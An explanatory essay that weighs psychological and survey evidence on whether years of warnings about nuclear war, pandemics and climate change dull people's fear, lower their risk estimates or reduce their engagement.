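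Boyer also gave some weight to habituation. He quotes the financier Bernard Baruch, who warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions" until they seem less threatening. After the tests moved underground and civil defence drills became less prominent, people had fewer reminders of the weapons. But the fear had not gone completely. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast one evening in November 1965, many people immediately thought a nuclear war had begun. Boyer doesn't say how many, so the episode proves little, but people who had dismissed the possibility of nuclear war would have been more likely to assume an ordinary power failure.

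Concern about nuclear war did not rise with every crisis either. Thompson repeated his study in May and June 1991, expecting the Gulf War to have made Canadians more likely to mention nuclear war when asked about their concerns. They were no more likely to do so, but the fighting had ended some months earlier and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

### The effects of *The Day After*

In November 1983 an American television network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Lifton had recommended that people imagine the real consequences of nuclear war, and a very large audience did so that evening. Dozens of researchers questioned people about the film, many of them both before and after the broadcast.

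According to Fiske's review of these studies, people spent more time thinking about nuclear war after seeing the film. They became more pessimistic about food, medical care, social order and their own chances of survival. Some reported more worry, and the emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought nuclear war was, and it did not change their views on arms control or their sense of political efficacy. In a 1970 study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, viewers similarly became more anxious and had less desire to survive a nuclear war, but did not change which policies they favoured.

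Here people pictured a nuclear war in detail and became more upset, but their estimates of its probability stayed about the same, even though psychologists had found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. This makes it more plausible that worry can also fade without lowering the estimate, though a study of a few weeks of publicity cannot establish the effects of twenty years of warnings.

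The effect of *The Day After* is hard to separate from that of the publicity around it. In one study, people who hadn't watched the film also thought more about nuclear war and felt more hopeless after the broadcast. The extra attention faded within several weeks. The broadcast didn't produce a flood of letters or calls to the White House or Congress, but people did ring a toll-free number and contact groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. The film dealt with the consequences of a war and offered viewers no suggestions for preventing one.

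### Research since the Cold War

Later research has not settled the question. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), a review that Fiske co-wrote, covers 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Most appeared either around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. The researchers rarely built on one another's work, and 84% of them had published only one article on the subject. The studies had more than 640,000 participants in total, but only 22% of the articles used samples that represented the general population. Only four studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance.

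The measures are also weak. Only 22 articles used validated scales for beliefs, such as how likely nuclear war is, and eight used them for feelings. Most of the scales date from around the end of the Cold War. The newer work comes largely from political scientists, who have more often asked when people would approve of using nuclear weapons than how likely or frightening they find nuclear war. Kause and colleagues found few articles on how Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had changed people's responses. They recommended longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. We would need such studies to learn whether long exposure lowers people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war.

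Researchers would also need a better measure of numbing. A 1991 scale was based on whether people said nuclear war was generally considered a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it, so silence adds to a person's numbness score. Thompson cites a psychologist who suggested that people who think nuclear war improbable are in denial, an interpretation Thompson called controversial. Researchers who adopt it will find that numb people give low estimates of the chance of war, whether or not numbing lowers those estimates, because they will have classed people as numb for giving low estimates.

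## How could repeated exposure change feelings, estimates and actions?

The surveys of the nuclear age could not show how hearing the same warning for years affects one person. Psychologists have described at least four processes that might be involved: habituation, deliberate damping of emotion, helplessness and exhaustion. All of them can leave a person less engaged, so we can't tell them apart by measuring attendance at meetings. They differ more in how we would expect them to affect worry, whether they should lower the person's stated estimate of the risk, and what should reverse them.

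### Four ways to lose interest in a catastrophe

Habituation requires no motive. Ruth, the disarmament volunteer, reads that two nuclear powers have put their missiles on alert, and her stomach tightens. The next such report bothers her less, and the tenth hardly bothers her at all. Her reaction weakens most over the first few reports, so her worry should fall quickly and then level off. The reaction can recover after a break or when the warning reaches her in an unfamiliar setting. Her attention would probably drift too, although she might keep going to the weekly meeting for years out of routine.

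In deliberate damping, Ruth expects that really picturing the dead will overwhelm her or make her feel obliged to give up more than she wants to, so she turns her attention elsewhere. We should see this only in people who have a reason to avoid the feeling and are good at controlling their emotions. Her estimate should stay at 20% if she thinks about dinner instead, but it may fall if she calms herself by saying that war won't really happen, because she may come to believe it.

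Helplessness starts with fear. Ruth thinks war is likely and looks for something to do about it, but finds nothing she believes would work. She is still afraid, so she tries to reduce her fear instead of the danger, perhaps by avoiding the news or deciding that campaigners exaggerate. Her worry starts high but may fall if the avoidance works.

Exhaustion comes from effort, so it should be worst among the people who do the most. A full-time organiser at Ruth's charity who works long weeks without recovering may come to find the work pointless, but being tired is not evidence that war has become less likely. Someone who reads the same warnings at home without acting on them should be fairly safe from this exhaustion.

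| Process | Worry | Stated estimate | Engagement | What should reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Falls quickly, then levels off | Holds, unless people judge the risk by their feelings | Attention drifts, routines may survive | A break, or a warning in a new setting |
| Deliberate damping | Falls in people with a motive and the skill | Holds, unless they calm themselves by playing down the danger | They avoid reminders but may keep working | Making the feeling less costly |
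| Helplessness | High at first, may fall with avoidance | Holds, or falls through denial | Falls | An action that they believe works |
| Exhaustion | Stays high or goes flat | Holds | Falls after heavy involvement | Rest or a lighter workload |

None of the processes in the table directly predicts that people will lower their estimate of the risk. Damping and helplessness can lead them to do so if they defend themselves by denying the danger. Habituation can lower the estimate only if people use their feelings to judge risk, and relying on feelings would also strengthen the effect of any other process that dulls fear.

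### Would duller feelings lower the number?

*Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) distinguishes "risk as feelings", our instinctive reactions to danger, from "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence. Psychologists call reliance on the feelings the *affect heuristic*. A crude formula shows what it could do to Ruth's estimate, E:

E = wF + (1 − w)R

F is the probability she would give based on fear alone, R is the probability she would give based on reasoning alone, and w is the weight she gives to fear, between 0 and 1. Suppose F and R both start at 20%, and after three years F has fallen to 5% while R has not changed. Her estimate falls to about 16% if w is 0.25, and to about 9% if w is 0.75. Even complete numbness would hardly change her estimate if she relied almost entirely on reasoning, but it could lower it a great deal if she relied mostly on fear.

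Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether people judge hazards by how they feel about them. They argued that riskier technologies should tend to have greater benefits, since societies would normally ban anything both dangerous and useless. Yet people who think a technology is risky usually think it has few benefits. A general feeling of liking or disliking the technology could produce both judgements.

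In their first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things such as pesticides, cars and nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the others took as long as they liked. The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on feeling. For each item, they calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. The average correlation was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others.

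The second study gave more than 200 students in Oregon a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Students who read about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits. But only half of the texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved opposite to the prediction 23% of the time.

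For our purposes, the study's weakness is that Finucane and colleagues inferred feelings from the pattern of ratings instead of measuring them. A student who reads that nuclear plants are safe might infer that the industry is well run and therefore useful, without any change in feeling. They also asked how risky things were, which mixes how likely an accident is with how bad it would be, whereas Ruth's 20% concerns only the likelihood of war.

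In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic death and then estimate how often various misfortunes occur. The sad report raised their estimates of many risks, including ones unrelated to the death, while a happy report lowered them. The change in feeling seems to have altered people's estimates, although they were judging how common familiar dangers are, not whether an unprecedented catastrophe will happen.

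Reading a sad newspaper story differs greatly from campaigning for years. The experiment added a feeling rather than removing one, as numbing does, and the readers' mood presumably passed within hours. The readers also had no earlier answer to repeat, while Ruth may remember that she always says 20%. *The Day After* upset some viewers but hardly changed how likely people thought nuclear war was. This suggests that w is small for this question, even among people who had not studied it.

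On the other hand, a slow change could be harder to correct than a sudden one. A person who has just read something upsetting can notice this and discount her mood, but few people notice that they have been getting slightly calmer every month for ten years. The experiments don't rule this out. If it is right, estimates of the risk should fall most when people answer quickly, as in telephone polls, and less when the same people have to write out their reasoning.

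### Repeated news can seem truer and less shocking

Experiments on repeated reports of wrongdoing are more useful because they measured belief and feeling in the same people. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged a bad deed less severely after repeatedly reading an identical description of it. In the two experiments that used news headlines, repetition lowered ratings of how unethical the deed was by about 3 points out of 100. But participants read the descriptions one after another and judged them minutes later, which is not how people normally encounter bad news.

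In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron recruited American adults online and texted them five headlines a day for 15 days, one every two hours from late morning. The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The researchers paid participants to reply to each text by saying how interesting they found the headline. Participants saw some headlines twice and others four, eight or 16 times, counting the final survey. On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated 16 false headlines, eight they had received and eight new.

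| Average rating out of 100 | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How unethical the deed was | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| How true the headline was | 47.33 | 51.12 |

The drop in condemnation was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation, or half the effect in the similar laboratory experiments. Participants still thought the deeds very wrong. They also felt less angry about the repeated deeds, and in the statistical analysis this accounted for about two thirds of the drop. A smaller part was associated with seeing the deeds as less unusual.

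These changes followed the curve that habituation predicts. Each doubling in the number of views lowered the unethicality rating by only about half a point, so most of the drop came from the first few repetitions. If the same curve continued beyond the 16 views that Pillai and colleagues tested, people would have to see a headline about a thousand times for its rating to fall by five or six points. Someone who has heard warnings for 20 years might then be hardly more numb than someone who has heard them for two.

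In the experiment, the same people became less angry about the same headlines while believing them more, so their belief did not simply follow their feelings. Their anger fell even though a cruelty might be expected to upset people more when they believe it really happened. A weak emotional reaction to old news is therefore poor evidence that a person has stopped believing it.

We can't assume the result applies to Ruth's estimate. A headline reports something that has supposedly already happened, so having seen it before is at least a weak reason to think it wasn't made up. A forecast of nuclear war concerns something that hasn't happened, and although hearing it again may make it more familiar, it may also remind the listener that earlier warnings did not come true. Repetition could also convince Ruth that experts are worried without convincing her that they are right. The direction of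 any effect would depend on what she hears repeated. A colleague who spends his days reading reassurances about deterrence should come to find those more believable.

The participants also changed how bad they thought an act was, which a forecaster would record separately from its probability. Ruth might keep her estimate at 20% while coming to see nuclear war as slightly less terrible. But the participants felt anger at a wrongdoer, and fear for one's own life may fade at a different rate or not at all.

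The study's results on the sixteenth day also leave out anyone who grew so tired of the messages that they stopped answering them, which matters for research on fatigue. In the second round of recruitment, 448 people signed up and only 312 gave complete responses. This did not distort the comparison between headlines, because everyone who finished had rated both kinds.

### Do people damp their feelings on purpose?

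The repetition experiments don't show whether people's anger faded by itself or they talked themselves out of it. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) tried to explain why compassion sometimes falls as the number of victims rises. They argued that people often suppress a feeling because they expect it to be a burden. On Slovic's account, which resembles psychophysical numbing, large groups don't trigger much emotion. Cameron and Payne thought that large groups could trigger a great deal, and that people anticipate this and protect themselves.

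In one experiment, 120 students read about either one child or eight children from Darfur, in Sudan, each with a photograph, a name and an age. The researchers told half of the students that they would later report how much they would donate, and the others only that they would rate their feelings. Students who expected the question about money felt more compassion for one child than for eight. Among those who did not expect it, the pattern reversed. A proposed explanation is that eight children look expensive to help. A separate group of 61 students had rated the cost of helping eight children higher than that of helping one.

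In one further experiment, compassion collapsed only among people skilled at regulating their feelings, and in another, only among people told to damp their feelings rather than let themselves feel. Participants also reported their emotion from second to second on a dial-like scale. Their ratings showed no surge of feeling for the group followed by a retreat, so they seem to have kept that feeling from ever getting as strong as it would for one person. This would fit a campaigner who reads about casualties all day and cannot remember suppressing any emotion.

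But the first experiment has failed to replicate. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated it online with the original materials and 1,177 Americans, about ten times as many people as in the original. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a question about donations. Their mood also fell further after they saw eight. The pattern that Cameron and Payne had found did not appear in the decision to donate or in the amount.

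Slovic, who belongs to the rival camp, co-wrote the replication, but its sample was large and its result was clear. One weakness is that 59% of the participants who had not been told about a donation expected to be asked for one anyway, compared with 67% of those who had been told. Pictures of suffering children apparently make people think of charity whatever the instructions. Hagman and colleagues therefore also compared participants by whether they said they had expected a request. Those who had expected one felt slightly more compassion, and there was still no collapse.

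The evidence that people numb themselves to avoid having to help is now rather weak, at least when helping means donating. The replication found no collapse of compassion for either theory to explain, and it did not repeat the two experiments on emotional skill and instructions. A 1994 study cited by Cameron and Payne gives damping some support. People who thought that helping would involve a large commitment chose to hear a less emotional appeal. Choosing a less emotional message is a way of damping emotion, and researchers could observe it directly in people who follow news of a threat for years.

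No one in these experiments was asked to estimate a probability, and a student who felt less for eight children had no reason to doubt that there were eight.

### Exhaustion is hard to separate from damping

Professional caregivers can develop *compassion fatigue*, a reduced sensitivity to the people they are supposed to help. Research cited by Cameron and Payne found that caregivers tend to report more of it when they are responsible for more people. This is consistent with the exhaustion row of the table. But some psychologists think caregivers stifle their compassion in advance because they fear exhaustion. If so, a heavy workload causes damping, possibly before the caregiver is exhausted.

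A holiday might help us tell exhaustion from suppression of feelings. An exhausted nurse should come back able to feel more for the same number of patients, at least for a while. A nurse who was suppressing her feelings because of her workload should start again on her first morning back, since the workload hasn't changed. In practice, people are probably both exhausted and suppressing their feelings, and habituation also predicts some recovery after a break.

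It is also unclear how far people who warn of catastrophe can be compared with nurses. Nurses care for patients who are suffering now, some of whom get better, while disarmament organisers deal mostly with reports, colleagues and politicians. Organisers can also become exhausted, but the cause may be dealing with politicians rather than the thought of nuclear war.

### When people are frightened and see nothing to do

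The *extended parallel process model*, developed by the communication researcher Kim Witte, is the best-known theory of how people react when they are frightened and see no remedy. It describes responses to a *fear appeal*, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. People first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, what they do next depends on their *efficacy*, their belief that they can do something to reduce the threat.

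The model then allows for two outcomes. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative Fear Appeals*, which describes a trial on heavy drinking, explains that people may adopt the behaviour that averts the threat (*danger control*) or resist the information about it (*fear control*). According to Witte, people turn to fear control when the threat seems large and their efficacy seems low. For example, a smoker who believes she can't quit might throw away a leaflet about the risks and keep smoking.

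Fear control need not involve disbelief. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defences that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People stopped paying attention, became aggressive towards the person warning them, or avoided the message by forgetting it, losing interest or minimising the threat. Only minimising the threat would necessarily change how they judged the danger, so Ruth could do all the others for years and still estimate 20%.

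The model predicts that a stronger threat will backfire when people have no effective response. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Raising the threat increased the recommended behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no effect when it was low. Raising efficacy increased the behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high. These results support the idea that fear motivates people only when they have an effective response, but they do not show that fear without one makes people do less.

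*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a much broader meta-analysis, which covered attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour and tested predictions from many theories. According to Mirjam Glessmer's blog summary, fear appeals had a positive effect under almost all conditions and hardly ever backfired. This counts against the strong form of Witte's prediction, that people regularly give up when they are frightened about a threat they feel unable to avert. If that were true, a review this broad should have found conditions in which fear did harm.

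The two meta-analyses still differ on whether fear achieves anything without efficacy. This may be partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted changes in attitude and intention, which are easier to produce than changes in behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on what people thought and intended, but only one study had measured behaviour. In that study, the same number of people got a tetanus vaccination whether or not the flipchart they saw included a fear appeal. Specialists also disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a campaign group, considers them ineffective.

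Both meta-analyses leave out what matters most for people who have lived with a threat for years. The experiments mostly measure responses soon after a message, but a message that moves people once may have no effect the hundredth time. Most of the experiments also concern problems that one person can act on. Someone frightened of tetanus can get vaccinated the same day and be safer whatever other people do. Ruth has no comparable option. A campaign that told her otherwise might keep her engaged for a while, but only as long as she didn't notice how little one evening a week can change.

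In the nuclear surveys, people who felt helpless were often less distressed than people who thought they could make a difference. This could mean that the helpless had controlled their fear, as Witte would predict. It could equally mean that frightened people look harder for something to do and persuade themselves that it will help. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to change people's sense of efficacy and then track their worry and estimates for years. The fear-appeal experiments usually stop soon after the message.

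## When does a falling estimate reflect survival rather than numbing?

A person who expects a nuclear war and then lives through forty years without one should lower her estimate of the danger, and she can do so while staying as frightened as ever. A falling estimate is therefore not proof of numbing. To judge whether it suggests numbing, we need to know how large a fall the years without a nuclear war justify.

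### What forty quiet years are worth

Tom, another invented member of Ruth's disarmament group, joined forty years ago. He believed then that nuclear war had some constant yearly rate, λ, but he was unsure what it was. His average guess was 2% a year. We can describe his uncertainty with a *gamma distribution*, a curve that spreads belief over all the positive values λ might have. Two numbers, a shape and a rate, fix the curve, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. Tom's curve has shape 1 and rate 50 years, so its mean is 1/50, or 2% a year. The quiet years change it as follows:

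1. With these settings, the weight Tom first gives to each value of λ is proportional to e^(−50λ). He favours low values but doesn't rule out 5% or even 10%.
2. If the true rate is λ, the chance of forty years without a war is e^(−40λ). That is 45% if λ is 2%, and 82% if λ is 0.5%.
3. Bayes' rule tells Tom to multiply his first weights by these chances: e^(−50λ) × e^(−40λ) = e^(−90λ).
4. The result is another gamma distribution, with shape 1 and rate 90 years. Its mean is 1/90, or about 1.1% a year.

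Tom's estimate changes as if he had started with a record of one war in fifty years and then added forty years with none. It falls by almost half, and the calculation doesn't depend on how he feels.

With shape 1 and rate b, the chance of a war within the next T years is T/(b + T). Tom's estimate for the next thirty years therefore falls from 30/80, or 37.5%, to 30/120, or 25%.

The fall is this large because Tom was so unsure at the start. If his curve had shape 10 and rate 500 years, its mean would also be 2%, but forty quiet years would lower it only to 10/540, or about 1.9%. Two veterans who began with the same estimate and lived through the same peace could therefore reasonably end up with different estimates if one had been surer than the other. If Tom chose 2% partly because there had been no nuclear war since 1945, he has already used those earlier years and should not count them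 again.

Ruth gave a 20% chance of war within thirty years, which fits a curve with shape 1 and rate 120 years. Three years without war should lower her answer to 30/153, or 19.6%. Lowering it to 5% would take 450 years without war. If her answer had dropped to 5% by the time she left the group, survival would not explain it, but a treaty, a good argument or numbing might.

### When quiet years are weaker evidence

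Tom's calculation assumes that the danger stays the same. Suppose he thinks it has just doubled because treaties have lapsed and governments have started threatening each other again. He would still estimate the old rate at about 1.1% from the forty quiet years, but he would put the new rate at 2.2%, slightly higher than his estimate when he joined.

We also learn little from quiet years before a danger begins. If a scientist predicts that a city will flood once the sea has risen by a metre, dry streets after ten centimetres don't show that she was wrong. Similarly, someone who fears an AI system that no company can build yet has little reason to be reassured by a quiet decade.

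An estimate of the chance of catastrophe before a fixed date can also fall because less time is left. Suppose a woman is certain that the chance of war is 1% a year. If we ask her in 2020 about a war before 2050, she should say about 26%. If we ask again in 2040, she should say about 10%. A researcher who compared the two answers might think she had changed her mind, even though she still believes the chance is 1% a year.

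A year without a war can still bring alarming evidence. Say Tom knows of four crises in forty years and thinks each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war. That works out at 1% a year, close to his estimate. If he then reads about eight more crises from the same period that governments had kept secret, the same reasoning gives 3%. But if each crisis had a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, all twelve would have ended without one only 28% of the time, so he has some reason to think they were less dangerous than they looked.

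Survival is hardest to interpret when the catastrophe would have left nobody to notice it. Anyone who looks back on human history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous that history was. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence of safety. But a patient who wakes from an operation could not have observed her own death either, and she still seems to have some reason to think the surgeon was competent. The disagreement is about whether we should treat our own existence as something that might not have happened, and it is unresolved.

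Survivorship bias matters less for disasters that leave survivors. Forty quiet years are about 1.8 times as likely if the yearly rate is 0.5% as they are if it is 2%. If a war would have killed half of us and we count only the people left alive, the ratio falls to about 1.5, so the quiet years are still some evidence for the lower rate. The ratio falls to 1, which means no evidence at all, only if the war would have killed everyone. Tom's calculation is therefore more reliable for nuclear war than for human extinction.

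### False alarms and near misses

People could also overreact to warnings that don't come true. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* with a game about icy roads. The 354 psychology students acted as a company that had to keep a town's roads clear, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $5,000 if it froze. Some students received advice from a decision aid on when to salt.

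In one version, the aid recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of these (64%) were false alarms. In another, it recommended salting 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Students who received the extra false alarms followed the advice less often, trusted the forecasts less and made choices that earned them less money. The researchers called the effect moderate. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance, so a warning service can't expect more people to comply just because it warns them a little less often.

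The students had a reason to ignore some of the extra advice. Only two of the eleven extra recommendations were correct, so following all eleven would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties. But the students did worse overall, which suggests that they ignored some good advice too. The researchers measured only trust and choices, so we can't tell whether the students also came to think that frost was less likely.

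Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions, and helped more than reducing false alarms did. This makes sense, because a mild night does not disprove a forecast of a 30% chance of frost. Similarly, after a quiet decade, a campaigner who puts the chance of war at 2% a year is in a better position than one who has been announcing that war is coming.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting action. People who stop acting may still be frightened. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm had repeatedly sounded by mistake. When the mayor drove to the evacuation site, nobody joined him. One resident said that she would probably still feel a rush of panic if the alarm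 went off, but would wait to find out whether it was real. She had lost trust in the alarm, but she doesn't sound numb.

Near misses can lower people's estimates when they should raise them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In one of their experiments, two groups saw data about failures, and one of them also read a paragraph about near misses.

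*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when a near miss makes people complacent and when it makes them act. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards and take more risks. On this account, someone who remembers the Cuban missile crisis as proof that leaders always step back would lower her estimate of the danger because she misread the evidence, even though she had paid attention to it and might have been terrified at the time.

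### Risk and caution during the COVID-19 pandemic

During the pandemic, researchers could track perceived risk, behaviour and reported infections over the same months. They had a practical reason to do so, because the idea of behavioural fatigue had been used to argue for delaying restrictions in Britain in March 2020, before anyone there had lived under them (Reicher and Drury, 2021, *Pandemic fatigue?*).

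In *COVID-19 risk perception* (2021), Schneider and colleagues surveyed a total of 6,281 people in the United Kingdom in five rounds between March 2020 and January 2021. Average perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.45 in March to 4.90 in July. By January it had risen to 5.35, not significantly different from the first round.

Between March and July, people took more precautions even as they came to see the virus as less of a risk. The researchers counted how many of eight voluntary measures people took, such as washing their hands more often or avoiding public transport. The average was lowest in March, reached 5.76 by July and was 5.94 in January. At any one time, people who saw more risk tended to take more precautions, but perceived risk explained only about 11% of the variation in behaviour.

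It is harder to say whether perceived risk matched the real danger. Schneider and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of 0.10, between perceived risk and confirmed cases. Perceived risk fell between March and May while confirmed cases rose, but this may not reflect complacency. Britain was testing few people in March, so confirmed cases are a poor guide to how infections changed, and a lockdown that had begun in the meantime gave people a reason to feel safer. Between September and January, cases rose steeply while perceived risk rose much less. The researchers mention habituation as one possible explanation. People's worldviews and sense of personal efficacy predicted perceived risk better than confirmed cases did.

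Each round also questioned new people, and the scale combined thoughts about the risk with feelings about it, so a lower score could mean a lower estimate, less worry or both. An Italian study by Savadori and Lauriola separated thoughts from feelings. *Are you afraid of COVID-19?* (Phillips, 2025) reports that perceived risk in that study fell over time because people's analysis of the risk changed, while their emotional response stayed high. Numbing would instead dull people's feelings and leave their estimate steady.

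The best evidence that caution faded comes from *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021), which used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and mobile-phone location data from 124. After adjustment for how strict the rules were, self-reported physical distancing fell by 15% between the first and sixth months of restrictions, then recovered about a fifth of the lost ground. The phone data also showed people spending less time at home and more in places such as shops, followed by a small reversal.

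Mask wearing rose throughout, ending 48% above its starting level. If people had simply stopped responding to the virus, they would probably have given up masks too. They seem instead to have cut back on the hardest precautions, since seeing nobody for six months is much harder than wearing a mask. They may also have learned from experience how to go out without catching the virus, which would have given them a reason to relax.

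Part of the decline in distancing may have been a response to changing danger. When Petherick and colleagues allowed for temperature, internet searches about COVID and whether deaths were rising, the decline shrank from 15% to 12%, and most of the later recovery disappeared. They found a smaller decline in countries where people tend to trust strangers. This suggests some people gave up on distancing because they thought others had, though a comparison between countries can't establish the cause.

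These studies do not show that caution fell faster than perceived risk. Distancing fell by 15% and British perceived risk fell by about 10% of its March score, but these figures come from different people answering different questions, and Petherick and colleagues had no repeated measure of perceived risk. In Britain, where the same surveys covered both, voluntary precautions increased as perceived risk fell.

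Reicher and Drury thought talk of fatigue misrepresented the public. They wrote in January 2021 that more than 90% of people in Britain were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, but that the news covered parties rather than people quietly watching television. Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19*, likewise saw no downward trend in British compliance that they could call fatigue.

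The main exception was self-isolation, which only about 18% of infected people and their contacts managed. Reicher and Drury attributed this to a lack of money and space. During the first lockdown, the most deprived people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the most affluent, though they were just as motivated. In New York, where people could get money, food, hotel rooms and help with their pets, as many as 95% complied.

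Their commentary had not been peer reviewed, but its figures are compatible with those of Petherick and colleagues. Someone who saw nobody at first and now sees friends once a fortnight is distancing less, but may still be following the rules most of the time. The objection is strongest against officials who took fatigue for granted, though it doesn't show that nobody grew tired.

Some people clearly did tire of pandemic advice. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* (2023) drew on 34,582 responses from Denmark and Germany and found that people who felt more weary and demotivated reported following the advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, increasing this demotivation also reduced their intention to follow the advice. However, the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the danger was also changing. Among pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden,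 adherence declined over the pandemic, and *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* offers both fatigue and the arrival of vaccines as explanations.

*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Their adherence stayed mostly stable, while their support for most measures rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, as one would expect of people who were still paying attention.

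## Did alarming messages tire the public of climate change?

Alarming messages probably do not explain most of the fall in Americans' belief in global warming between 2006 and 2009. Political conflict fits the timing better, and the best-known experiment that found a backlash against frightening climate messages was very small. But the original claim of apocalypse fatigue is still worth examining because, unlike Lifton's theory of numbing, it predicts that warnings lower belief itself.

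### What the claim was meant to explain

In April 2008, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that global warming was happening. In October 2009 only 56% did, and the share who thought humans were causing it had fallen from 47% to 36%. Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, published their essay on apocalypse fatigue a few weeks later to explain the drop. Their argument runs roughly like this:

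1. Climate change seems distant, is hard to picture and has no obvious enemy, so most people pay it little attention.
2. Campaigners respond with louder and more frightening warnings, and tell people that they must change how they live.
3. Many people need to feel that the existing social order is fair and legitimate. Psychologists call the defence of that feeling *system justification*, and demands for sacrifice provoke it.
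4. When these people hear that the science requires them to give up their way of life, they decide that something is wrong with the science.
5. Some campaigners make this easier by going well beyond what scientists agree on.

People who respond like this belong in the first row of the table, loss of belief. But the argument barely depends on long exposure, since a man who resents being told to give up his car can reject the science after one documentary. Repetition matters more in a version of the claim by Roger Pielke, a professor at the University of Colorado. According to Big Think's *Science and Yale Environment 360 on Climate Fatigue*, he suggested in 2009 that campaigners who sound the alarm too loudly may cause part of their audience to tune out. People who tune out pay less attention but may keep the same beliefs.

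In the same essay, Nordhaus and Shellenberger wrote that about two thirds of Americans had accepted global warming for most of two decades, whether news coverage was heavy or light, and that most people weren't paying much attention. This is a problem for their thesis, because it is hard to see how people could tire of warnings they had barely noticed.

Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (May 2006) may have reached people whom earlier warnings had missed. In a later speech, *The Long Death of Environmentalism*, Shellenberger and Nordhaus argued that the film backfired, because after its release more Americans came to think that the news exaggerated global warming. In Gallup's polls, that group grew from 30% in March 2006 to 35% in March 2008. This five-point rise is modest and could have had other causes.

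### Recession or politics?

Andrew Kohut, who ran the Pew survey, thought the economy was the main cause of the drop. Lyle Scruggs, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, and Salil Benegal later reached a similar conclusion. Scruggs thought the shift in opinion was mainly related to public worries about the economy, according to UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*. On this account, people who fear for their jobs give environmental problems a lower priority and may also become more likely to doubt that the problems exist.

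Nordhaus and Shellenberger pointed out in reply that the decline began before the financial crisis. Belief in global warming had already dropped from 79% in July 2006 to 71% in April 2008, so recession can't be the whole explanation. But belief then fell about twice as fast, by roughly 0.8 points a month compared with 0.4 before, so something else seems to have happened after the spring of 2008.

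A surge in alarming messages does not obviously explain the fall in belief. In a 2012 interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), the sociologist Robert Brulle said that media coverage of climate change had peaked in 2007 and 2008, then declined to about its 2002 level. Belief was falling fastest when coverage was at its peak or already past it. Fatigue could build up slowly and appear late, but almost any pattern in the polls would fit a theory that allows an unspecified delay.

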